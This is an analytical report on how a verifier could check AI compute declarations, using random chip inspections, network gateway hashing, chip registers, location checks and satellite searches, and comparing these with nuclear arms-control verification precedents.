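Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s spends a year on an undeclared run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP per second, each chip can do 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run needs 1.47 million chip-days, or about 4,030 chips for a year. A chip picked at random for inspection has a 4.03% chance of being one of them.

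The chip must also have saved a snapshot. At 0.1 snapshots a day, it saves three in an average 30-day period, and the chance that it saves at least one is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. That makes q about 3.83%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, the verifier needs:

ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0383) ≈ 59 inspections a year

This comes to about five chips every 30 days (Shavit's table gives 60 a year). The verifier may have to wait to catch the run, though, because the chance of catching it in any one 30-day period is only about 17%.

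The formula assumes that the chips run at full speed, which favours the operator. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the run would occupy about 10,000 chips, and 23 inspections a year would be enough.

If the rule limits the size of a run, a snapshot from before the run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least 2H, or 2.54 × 10^26 FLOP in this example. Halving H to catch runs of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP doubles the number of inspections to about 119. This limitation matters less if operators must declare every run, since a snapshot that fits no declared run would then show a violation, whatever the run's size.

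An operator might try to keep a run's chips out of the sample by using fewer of them for longer. Each inspection is then less likely to pick one of those chips, but the run lasts through more inspections. Shavit found that these effects nearly cancel out, with the chance of detection falling by less than 5% even for a run 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

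### What larger fleets change

Shavit published these figures in 2023, using a generous worldwide total of 10 million chips, more than five times the global stock in 2022. Fleets have since grown. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* estimates that one Meta site, Eagle Mountain, has computing power equal to 151,000 H100s, so an operator with 100,000 chips is no longer especially large.

The number of inspections needed grows with the fleet. With a million H100s, the same run takes up 0.4% of the chips, and the verifier needs about 600 inspections a year. If the chips are three times as fast, the run needs a third as many of them, and the number of inspections rises to about 1,800. A limit fixed in FLOP therefore takes more inspections to enforce every year, unless the verifier looks only for the largest runs, which are growing too.

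Even so, the workload looks manageable. Shavit calculates that to find a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check 232,000 chips a year. That would take 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. Treating the whole world as one operator also covers the case where a government makes several companies each contribute a few chips to a secret run.

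Exempt chips are a bigger problem. Scientists also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the firmware to tell that work from training. Schools and small research groups may also find the rules too burdensome. Until someone solves these problems, operators would have to leave some chips out, and the guarantee would cover only the chips they let the verifier monitor.

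### Recording what leaves the data centre

Snapshots require new firmware on every chip. A verifier could instead monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that does this, called the Secure Gateway Device. It is meant to stop an operator from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the building.

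Traffic normally arrives encrypted, and a gateway inside the data centre decrypts it. The device sits just behind that gateway, before the traffic spreads out to the servers. Everything entering or leaving has to pass through it, and it processes outgoing traffic in three ways:

- **Scrubbing.** Every packet of data has a header with technical details such as port numbers, and an operator could hide a message in its choice of these. The device overwrites them with random values, or with zeros where the field is only padding.
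- **Re-timing.** An operator could also send a message through the gaps between packets, much like Morse code. The device holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
- **Hashing.** The device hashes the contents of the packets and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the contents.

Neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. The random values come from a digital coin flip, in which each side commits to a number before seeing the other's and the device combines the two. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving with them. The operator also re-times the hashes so that the verifier's equipment can't leak secrets through their timing. The verifier uses its own splitter to check that the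 operator hasn't altered them.

The verifier later picks some hashes at random. For each one, the operator has to send the original inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that the result gives the same hash. If a share m of the records is false, the chance that k challenges find at least one false record is:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − m)^k

If 0.1% of records are false, the chance that at least one of 3,200 random challenges hits a false record is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or 96%. The number of challenges needed for that chance doesn't depend on the amount of traffic, so it is the same whether a data centre sends a million messages or a trillion.

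Storing all this data is affordable. For 100,000 chips used only to answer users, Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They also found that hashing each token separately puts the operator's customers at risk, because the verifier can hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matches. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or calculating each hash over many messages.

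### What the network tap would miss

The challenges test only the traffic that the device recorded. A training run that sends nothing out of the building creates no false records, so the challenges can't find it. Cankaya and colleagues argue that a cluster whose declared work checks out would have had no time or spare chips for anything else. That holds only if the verifier knows how much work the chips could have done, which the traffic records don't show.

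The device therefore works best against an operator that needs to move a finished model elsewhere. Even then, the operator can hide information in the model's answers to users. Rounding differences mean that a verifier has to accept slightly different outputs, and an operator can use this variation to encode about 0.1 bits per token. On 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second. At that rate, the operator could send out a model of a trillion 16-bit parameters, or 2 terabytes, in less than five days.

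This is a worst case, in which every chip is serving users and the operator controls every answer. Exactly repeatable inference would close most of this channel. The other leaks that Cankaya and colleagues examined are much smaller. For example, faking hardware failures at the normal rate would leak only about 1 kilobit a day.

The operator could also bypass the cables by having someone carry the data out, since 2 terabytes fits on a pocket-sized drive. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the verifier monitor who enters the building and which devices they touch, and install sensors for suspicious radio and sound signals. But an operator that only wants to use its secret model inside the data centre, for example to help with its own research, needs to get very little information out.

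Taps on the cables between chips would be more useful for finding hidden training, because the chips exchange updates over those cables. Cankaya and colleagues have left the feasibility of those taps to a later paper, so there are no results yet. No one has built the gateway device either. A software simulation of it handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built hardware that scrubs headers at that speed, so the gap is probably an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

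### Keeping a register of chips

Snapshots and taps both need a list of chips or data centres to monitor. Shavit proposes starting the list at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, and an international body could monitor their production lines, for instance by video. Each chip would have a permanent identity number, and the list would record its owner from the first sale onwards. If chips went missing on the way, the last holder would be responsible.

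The random inspections also test the register, because an operator that has sold or moved a chip can't produce it. The register also has to record broken chips carefully, because an operator with a million chips could falsely report 1% of them as destroyed and secretly use those 10,000. Shavit suggests investigating any large loss.

A register might count every chip correctly and still list the wrong owner if a buyer lies about who it is. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies.

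Nor would a new register automatically include the older chips that companies have already sold and that governments may be unable to find.

### Checking where chips are

A location check can show whether a chip is still at its registered location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main method. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China.

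An operator can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. The proof of identity is a more serious weakness because it relies on a secret key inside the chip. Someone who extracts the key can install it in another machine at the approved address and move the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising chips by their physical quirks instead. This method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

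External signals also can't reach chips in a data centre with no outside connection, and a government would probably use such a data centre for a secret project. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, suggests on-site audits of these data centres.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that signal-based checks backed by physical inspections are the best available approach, ahead of inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail in their chips. According to the report, the checks should produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but they also have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

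The United States may soon require such checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters of advanced AI chips use some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

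Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that the company could meet its chip-tracking requirements (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The chip industry's trade group had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. On-site audits are only one of several options, and the text calls for them to be "periodic". Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, since otherwise an operator can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. This criticism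 is fair, and Shavit's calculation depends on random selection for the same reason.

A more basic limit for checking compute declarations is that the law wouldn't create a register of the chips in American data centres, where American developers do much of their training. The March text covers chips that companies export or that change hands abroad.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which does some tracking of chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no timetable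 and didn't explain exactly how it will confirm locations, and that knowing where a chip is doesn't show who is using it. A chip can pass every location check while training an undeclared model for a customer in another country.

### What smuggling cases show

Smuggling figures give some idea of how many chips escape existing controls, but they come from investigators and prosecutors, so they include only detected cases. CSET says the total is unknown.

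In March 2026, US prosecutors said an intermediary had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that about $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors (Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026)). No court has ruled on these claims, but they show why counting servers isn't enough. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would read data from the chip itself, which a replica couldn't supply.

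The price in another case gives a rough estimate of how many chips that was. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia, or about $37,500 each. At that price, $510 million buys roughly 13,600 chips.

Other figures vary widely. The research group C4ADS identified only $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving along smuggling routes in the region between 2022 and 2025, but linked $4.6 billion of purchases to one Singapore company, Megaspeed (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive says Nvidia has counted all its chips there. If he is right, almost none of the $4.6 billion should count as smuggling.

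### Finding undeclared data centres

A verifier can also look for data centres in satellite images. Large ones are hard to hide because their huge cooling equipment is visible from above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how its researchers combine these images with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity. At Eagle Mountain, cars parked at the entrances and cooling fans blurred by movement helped them conclude that two buildings were in operation.

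This works well for sites that companies aren't trying to hide. Epoch AI finds many of them through news reports and its own earlier research. In November 2025, its map covered only an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI compute. Even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it.

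A data centre below 100 megawatts can be very powerful. Epoch AI's figures for Eagle Mountain are 133 megawatts for the equivalent of 151,000 H100s. At that ratio, 100 megawatts would run about 113,000 H100s, and the 29,000 chips in the running example would need about 26 megawatts, plus cooling. To hide a site of that size, a government could put it inside an existing factory.

A verifier could also search electricity records for undeclared sites. A 26-megawatt site uses about 61 gigawatt-hours in 100 days, so its electricity supplier would know about it. But other industrial customers use as much, and bills don't show what the electricity was used for. A foreign verifier would also need access to the records, and an operator with its own generators might not appear in them.

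A power meter at a declared site reveals undeclared chips only if they account for a large enough share of the site's total power draw. At the Eagle Mountain ratio, 7,200 extra chips would draw about 6 megawatts, which would stand out at a site declared to use 20 megawatts but be much easier to miss at one declared to use several hundred.

### How much training the gaps allow

The table shows how much training each gap would allow in 100 days at 40% utilisation. The examples are illustrative, and nobody has shown that an operator used chips in these ways.

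| What the verifier misses | Chips | Possible training in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of a 100,000-chip fleet, exempt from snapshots | 5,000 H100s | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chips from one alleged smuggling operation | About 13,600, if similar to H100s | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Older chips that no register covers | 100,000 A100s | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| One undeclared site just below 100 megawatts | About 113,000 H100s | 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

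All four exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the last two also exceed the 10^26 threshold used in California and New York. The estimate for older chips assumes that someone could gather 100,000 of them, which would be difficult to do unnoticed.

Random inspections can also reveal whether an operator has moved registered chips to an undeclared site. If it moved 5,000 of its 100,000 registered chips, inspectors who asked to see 59 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that it couldn't produce. But this test wouldn't detect a hidden site that used only chips that were never registered, such as smuggled or older ones.

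## Where do comparisons with physical arms control fail?

Chip registers, random inspections and satellite searches have precedents in arms control. Shavit compares AI chips with the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb, and under the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use them only for fuel. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks compares AI training with a 1963 dispute over nuclear tests, but calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". In other words, arms control can offer ways to check an agreement, even if rival states have less reason to agree to limits on AI.

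Even the methods carry over only if the reasons people trusted the evidence then also apply to computers. The table lists five precedents.

| Precedent | Quantity measured | Owner of the instrument | Protection against false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests | Ground movement | Mostly the country where the station stood | Stations in other countries; inspections on the ground |
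| Nuclear material accounting | Amount and composition of uranium and plutonium | The plant's operator, with some IAEA instruments | Inspectors' own measurements, seals and cameras |
| Missile-test telemetry | Acceleration, fuel use and other flight readings | The country testing the missile | Limits on encryption; exchanged recordings; the other side's radar |
| Signed seismic sensors | Ground movement | The monitoring country, on its rival's territory | Digital signatures; a sealed case that detects tampering |
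| Warhead templates | Radiation from a sealed object | Either side, after both have examined the equipment | Comparison with a warhead of known origin |

### Earthquakes, explosions and the number seven

In 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to detect, and the scientists had data from only one, of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the search for a comprehensive test ban, describes the only method they accepted for telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, it should first move down at some of them.

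The Western scientists pointed out that a country running its own stations could reverse the recorded direction of ground motion by swapping a few wires. An AI operator could similarly forge its chips' counters. But the waves from a large explosion also reach stations abroad, which the country can't rewire, whereas no instrument in another country records how busy a chip is.

In late 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed placing sealed automatic stations, nicknamed "black boxes", on each other's territory. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, the Soviet negotiator Tsarapkin says these stations would only check that the national stations were working properly, so three would be enough. The Americans also wanted them to help identify earthquakes, which would take more stations. In *Letter to Chairman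 Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) asked for observers to take readings at the black boxes with portable seismometers.

Random sampling carries over well from arms control to computing. A verifier that can't afford a meter on every chip could put meters on a random sample and compare their readings with the operator's telemetry.

A host that installs a sealed monitoring device can defeat it without breaking the seal. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner warned Kennedy that the Soviet Union could install "tamper-proof" American equipment in a way that made a nuclear explosion look natural. If it did this at ten of a hundred stations, ten random inspections a year would have about a two-in-three chance of exposing it in the first year. Probes that measure electrical current have the same weakness, since even a perfectly sealed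 probe can be placed around the wrong cable.

The talks then stalled over the number of on-site inspections. Washington had asked for 12 to 20 a year in the Soviet Union, then for eight to ten, and by February 1963 for seven (TIME's *world test ban chronology*). Moscow offered two or three. American research suggested that 10 to 15 large seismic events a year in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. If inspectors chose at random among 15 events, one of which was a secret test, they would have a 47% chance of visiting the test's location with seven inspections and a 20% chance with three.

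Seismology could supply those percentages but couldn't show which was high enough. War on the Rocks describes both sides' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

Inspectors are more likely to detect a large training run than an underground nuclear explosion. The explosion happens once, in one place, but a training run occupies thousands of chips for months, so inspectors can find it by checking a small random sample of chips.

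Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to verifying AI compute than it was to inspecting seismic events. In another *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, sent to Kennedy in 1963, Wiesner noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, which were remote and held few military secrets. He therefore suggested accepting three inspections for the whole country and adding a separate quota for those two areas. AI verifiers can't count on secrets being elsewhere, because the chips they most want to check may be doing an operator's most secret work.

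### From a reading to an amount

Seismologists also had to estimate an explosion's size from the strength of its waves. They used formulas of the form:

magnitude = a + b × log(yield in kilotons)

The values of a and b depend on the rock. Richards and Zavales give three versions, which produce very different yields for an explosion of magnitude 4.75:

| Formula | a | b | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
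|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently used by American experts around 1960 | 3.9 | 0.67 | About 19 kilotons |
| Nevada test site, published in 1981 | 3.92 | 0.81 | About 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, published in 1992 | 4.45 | 0.75 | About 2.5 kilotons |

In 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which it thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. By these later figures, the limit would have been about four times as strict at the Soviet site as in Nevada.

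Estimating computation from energy use is similar to estimating an explosion's yield from seismic waves, but harder. The energy that Nvidia's A100 uses per operation varies about 25-fold, which limits how much hidden work a power meter can rule out. Seismologists could improve their formula for each test site with data from more explosions because the rock underneath stayed the same. But an AI operator can change its number format or clock speed within a day, and every new generation of chips needs its own measurements.

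A country could also weaken the seismic signal deliberately. In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. But digging the cavity was a major project. The United States planned one for a test explosion of 100 tons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started construction.

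Changing a number in a log takes almost no effort, but disguising training from a power meter takes much more, as does digging a cavity to muffle an underground nuclear test. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that worked best required 93% to 267% more computation. Comparisons with seismology are therefore much stronger for meters outside the chip than for records that the operator writes.

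### Why missile telemetry was harder to fake

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, seems closer to AI verification because it relied on readings from the inspected country's own instruments. During a flight test, instruments in the missile measured its acceleration, fuel use and stage separation. The testing country had to broadcast these readings, mostly without encryption, and later hand over recordings. The other country could use the data to estimate, for example, how heavy a load the missile could carry.

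These readings were hard to fake. The engineers testing the missile needed accurate readings, and they received the same broadcast as the other side. A country could have broadcast false numbers and stored the true ones on board for later recovery, but the treaty restricted such storage. The readings also had to match the flight that the other side tracked by radar.

AI companies need accurate telemetry too, but an operator's software can send true readings to its engineers and false ones to the verifier. The verifier also has no equivalent of radar for tracking a training run from abroad. To get similar protection, it would need to receive the readings directly from the source, at the same time as the operator's engineers, and compare them with readings from its own meter.

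### What a signature on a seismometer protects

When a country monitors its rival with a seismometer on the rival's territory, the host might forge the readings, and the monitoring country might use the device to spy. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a way to address both risks. The sensor encrypts each message with a secret key, and the host has a different key that can decrypt messages but can't create them. The host can therefore read everything before it leaves the country.

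Each message contains something the monitoring country expects, such as 16 zeros after a 48-bit reading, so that forgeries are easy to spot. If the host invents an encrypted message at random, the chance that it decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros is 1 in 65,536. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* describes a version in which a tamper-proof module signs each block of readings and sends it to both countries.

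*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes how to combine several such systems so that each country has to trust only the part it supplied. Nobody can create an undetectable forgery unless all the parties cooperate. Simmons calls this a complete technical solution, but it assumes that the sensor is sound and protects only against forging, changing or resending data. The signatures would still have been valid if the host had installed the seismometer in the way Wiesner feared.

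That assumption is more reasonable for a seismometer than for a chip's activity counter. A seismometer is a simple device that measures ground motion, and a monitoring country can build it, seal it and inspect its installation. The counter is part of a complex machine that runs the operator's software. A clamp-on current probe that signs its own readings is much closer to the kind of sensor Simmons had in mind.

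Replayed readings illustrate the difference because a copy of a digital reading is identical to the original, so its age can't be determined from the numbers alone. A sensor design from Sandia National Laboratories (2019) therefore signs data at the source, numbers every message and destroys its secret key if it detects tampering. Like the random number in a chip's attestation, the message numbers can be used to detect an old message, but not old readings that someone feeds in before signing.

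Earthquakes also help expose replayed seismic data. According to Richards and Zavales, about ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves comparable to those from the 1.7-kiloton test. Stations in many countries record them, so if one station replays last week's data, today's earthquakes will be missing from its record. AI chips have no natural equivalent, but a verifier can create an artificial one by sending them problems at random moments and timing the answers, as Monfared and colleagues did.

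Simmons also discovered that the monitoring country could hide messages in the signatures. In the simplest case, the sensor has two secret keys that encrypt the same reading into different messages, and both messages decrypt to that reading. By choosing between the keys, the sensor sends one secret bit with each reading, and the host sees nothing wrong. Two signature schemes of the period could carry as much hidden information as open information. A data centre's owner would have the same reason to worry about a rival's signing device, so the network gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed sends only hashes that the operator can recalculate.

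### Counting plutonium and counting chip time

Nuclear inspectors rely on the fact that uranium and plutonium don't disappear when someone changes the books. For each period, a plant's operator calculates:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

IAEA inspectors check a plant's records against their own measurements and laboratory samples. The two never match exactly because every measurement has some error. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the overall error is 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

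The same kind of accounting works for chips, because a chip that leaves one building has to be somewhere else. It works less well for computing time, because the operator can record some training as idle time and the totals will still match.

Nuclear inspectors can also reweigh plutonium a month later, but no one can measure a chip's past computation. The verifier has to rely on evidence saved at the time, such as meter readings or snapshots of the model's weights, and the operator can rewrite a log without leaving a gap.

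A trained model is also harder to track than a material like plutonium, because copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, while taking plutonium from a store reduces the amount left. Shavit warns that once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it undetectably.

*Nuclear Arms Control at Sandia* (DeLand, 2015) describes how physical size helped American inspectors verify a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that banned nuclear missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. At a factory in Votkinsk, beams at the gate measured the outline of each vehicle that left. Inspectors let a vehicle through if it was too small to hold a banned missile, and took a closer look if it wasn't. The system ran from 1988 to 2010.

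Checks at a data centre's gate can help find a truckload of chips leaving the site, but stopping a finished model would require very different checks. A model with a trillion parameters could leave over a 100-gigabit link in less than three minutes.

### Comparing a warhead with a template

DeLand describes two ways to confirm that a sealed object is a nuclear warhead. Inspectors can measure attributes such as the mass and composition of its nuclear material, or compare its radiation with a template from a warhead of known origin. A signature check on an AI chip resembles the template method and also depends on a genuine reference.

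Inspectors could make a fake reference warhead less likely by choosing one at random from missiles ready for use, because a country that depends on those missiles has little reason to arm them with fakes. Similarly, an AI verifier could record a chatbot while it answers paying customers, who would complain if the answers were nonsense. This would be good evidence that the chips were running the chatbot, but it wouldn't show that they were doing nothing else.

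Templates also suit objects that change slowly. Nuclear material decays at a known rate, so inspectors can predict how a warhead's radiation should change over the years. An AI company may replace its model or update its software at any time.

### When software comes between the event and the reading

Physical sensors lose much of their advantage when the readings pass through software that someone else controls. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Ralph Langner, a security researcher who analysed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them repeatedly during the attack, so the staff did not see what the sensors were actually measuring.

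If each sensor had signed and numbered its own readings, Stuxnet's replay of old data would have been detectable. A signature added later by the infected computer would only have certified the false readings. Stuxnet also had to break into a plant whose staff were trying to keep the centrifuges working, whereas an AI operator that falsifies its own declaration already runs the software and wouldn't have to break in.

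Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests even though the test readings were accurate. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that about 480,000 of the company's diesel cars in the United States contained software that recognised official tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and reduced them at other times. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

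In the laboratory emissions tests that Volkswagen cheated on, the testers owned their instruments, and nobody had tampered with them. Signing every measurement would have made no difference, because the software changed how the cars ran during the tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

A compute verifier faces the same risk whenever the operator knows a test is under way. The operator could run only declared work while inspectors record a reference, or run that work less efficiently while inspectors measure its energy use. The verifier therefore has to repeat its measurements at random times during normal operation, without giving the operator's software any sign that a test has begun.

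### What digital evidence does better

The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that computing power is a good target for verification because frontier AI needs a lot of physical, measurable hardware, and because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A large training run also draws many megawatts for weeks or months.

Digital records have advantages that physical evidence lacks, such as that a verifier can use them to repeat a computation. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground and reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. Latter refused to accept this without more details. Richards and Zavales consider the Soviet report plausible, but the Americans couldn't repeat the explosion to check it.

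A hash commitment fixes the inputs to a segment of training, and several laboratories can re-run identical copies of the segment. Nuclear inspectors can't do this with a plutonium sample, because each laboratory has to work on a different piece. These advantages apply only to work the operator has declared.

The history of seismology also gives a reason not to dismiss AI verification too early. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes that nobody could distinguish from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists had found the true number was about zero. Richards and Zavales say that monitoring reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963 by the late 1960s, but that was a few years too late for the treaty.

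AI researchers could improve their detectors much as seismologists improved the detection of nuclear tests, and their experiments would cost far less than a nuclear explosion. But AI operators can adapt to a detector, whereas the Earth didn't change in response to better seismometers. Chips and training methods also keep changing, even when nobody is trying to cheat.

### When a comparison holds

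An arms-control precedent is a good guide to a compute check if the check meets these conditions:

1. A false declaration changes something physical, and hiding that change would cost the operator a lot of time, money or computation.
2. The verifier can inspect the instrument and its installation, and the instrument signs each reading before the operator's software can alter it.
3. The verifier knows how the reading relates to the amount of computation on the chips and settings in use.
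4. The operator can't tell when a test is taking place, or can't change its behaviour quickly enough to pass.

A current probe on a chip's power cable can meet the first two conditions, so the comparison with a seismometer is reasonable for detecting undeclared activity. The comparison fails when the verifier tries to calculate FLOP from power readings without knowing the number format and clock speed. A chip register modeled on nuclear accounting can show where the chips are, but not what they computed.

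An operator's own log meets none of these conditions. It is more like a company's accounts, which auditors check against records from banks, customers and suppliers. The equivalent records for AI training would include chip sales, electricity bills and the logs of any cloud provider independent of the developer.

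## How would the checks be combined, and what would they reveal?

No single check covers a whole declaration, so a verifier has to combine several. Baker and colleagues group the available checks into six layers, each a set of similar checks that together cover the whole declaration, including anything the operator left out. Any one layer could verify a declaration alone if it worked perfectly, and the other five are there in case it has flaws.

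| Layer | Evidence | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the chips' work | Some versions are on the market, but probably not secure enough | Fixing a flaw may mean replacing the chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Needs research; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Nobody has a complete method for working out from the traffic what ran |
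| Sensors outside the chip, with re-running | Power draw and repeated samples of work | Needs research, but would fit existing chips | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent answers | Could start soon | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacking | Already exists | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

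The layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need no new technology. In a whistleblower programme, employees would confidentially see some of their employer's declarations. They would also meet the verifier's staff regularly in person, making it harder for the employer to silence them.

OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model lists 287 contributors. If hiding a run took that many people, and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 94%. With ten carefully chosen people, it would be 10%. Baker and colleagues expect evidence from insiders to weaken as AI systems take over engineering work, because a violation will need fewer accomplices.

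The technical layers will take longer. Baker and colleagues think operators could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Chips' built-in security also has a mixed record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related features. A hardware flaw may be fixable only by replacing the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

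Estimates of the time needed depend on the design. The figures Ansari cites for on-chip meters add up to five and a half to eight years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would install purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres.

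### When does another check help?

An operator can cheat in whichever way a layer of checks is least likely to catch. If a layer catches 99% of false claims about declared runs but only 30% of undeclared data centres, an operator who wants to cheat would do better to build an undeclared data centre. A second layer helps because the operator then has to hide the data centre from both.

How much combining two checks helps depends on whether they fail for separate reasons. Suppose each catches a violation 80% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time, so together they catch 96%.

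Now suppose there is a 10% chance that something disables both checks at once, such as a compromised supplier that made parts for both. Each check still catches 80% overall, so it must miss about 11% of violations when the supplier is honest. The chance that n such checks all miss a violation is:

missed = c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

Here c is the chance of the shared failure (0.1), and m is the share that each check misses otherwise (0.111).

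| Number of checks | Caught, if failures are independent | Caught, with the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.9% |
| 6 | 99.99% | 90.0% |

With the shared failure, the detection rate cannot exceed 90%, however many checks are used. A verifier with three checks would gain far more from finding a second supplier than from adding a fourth check.

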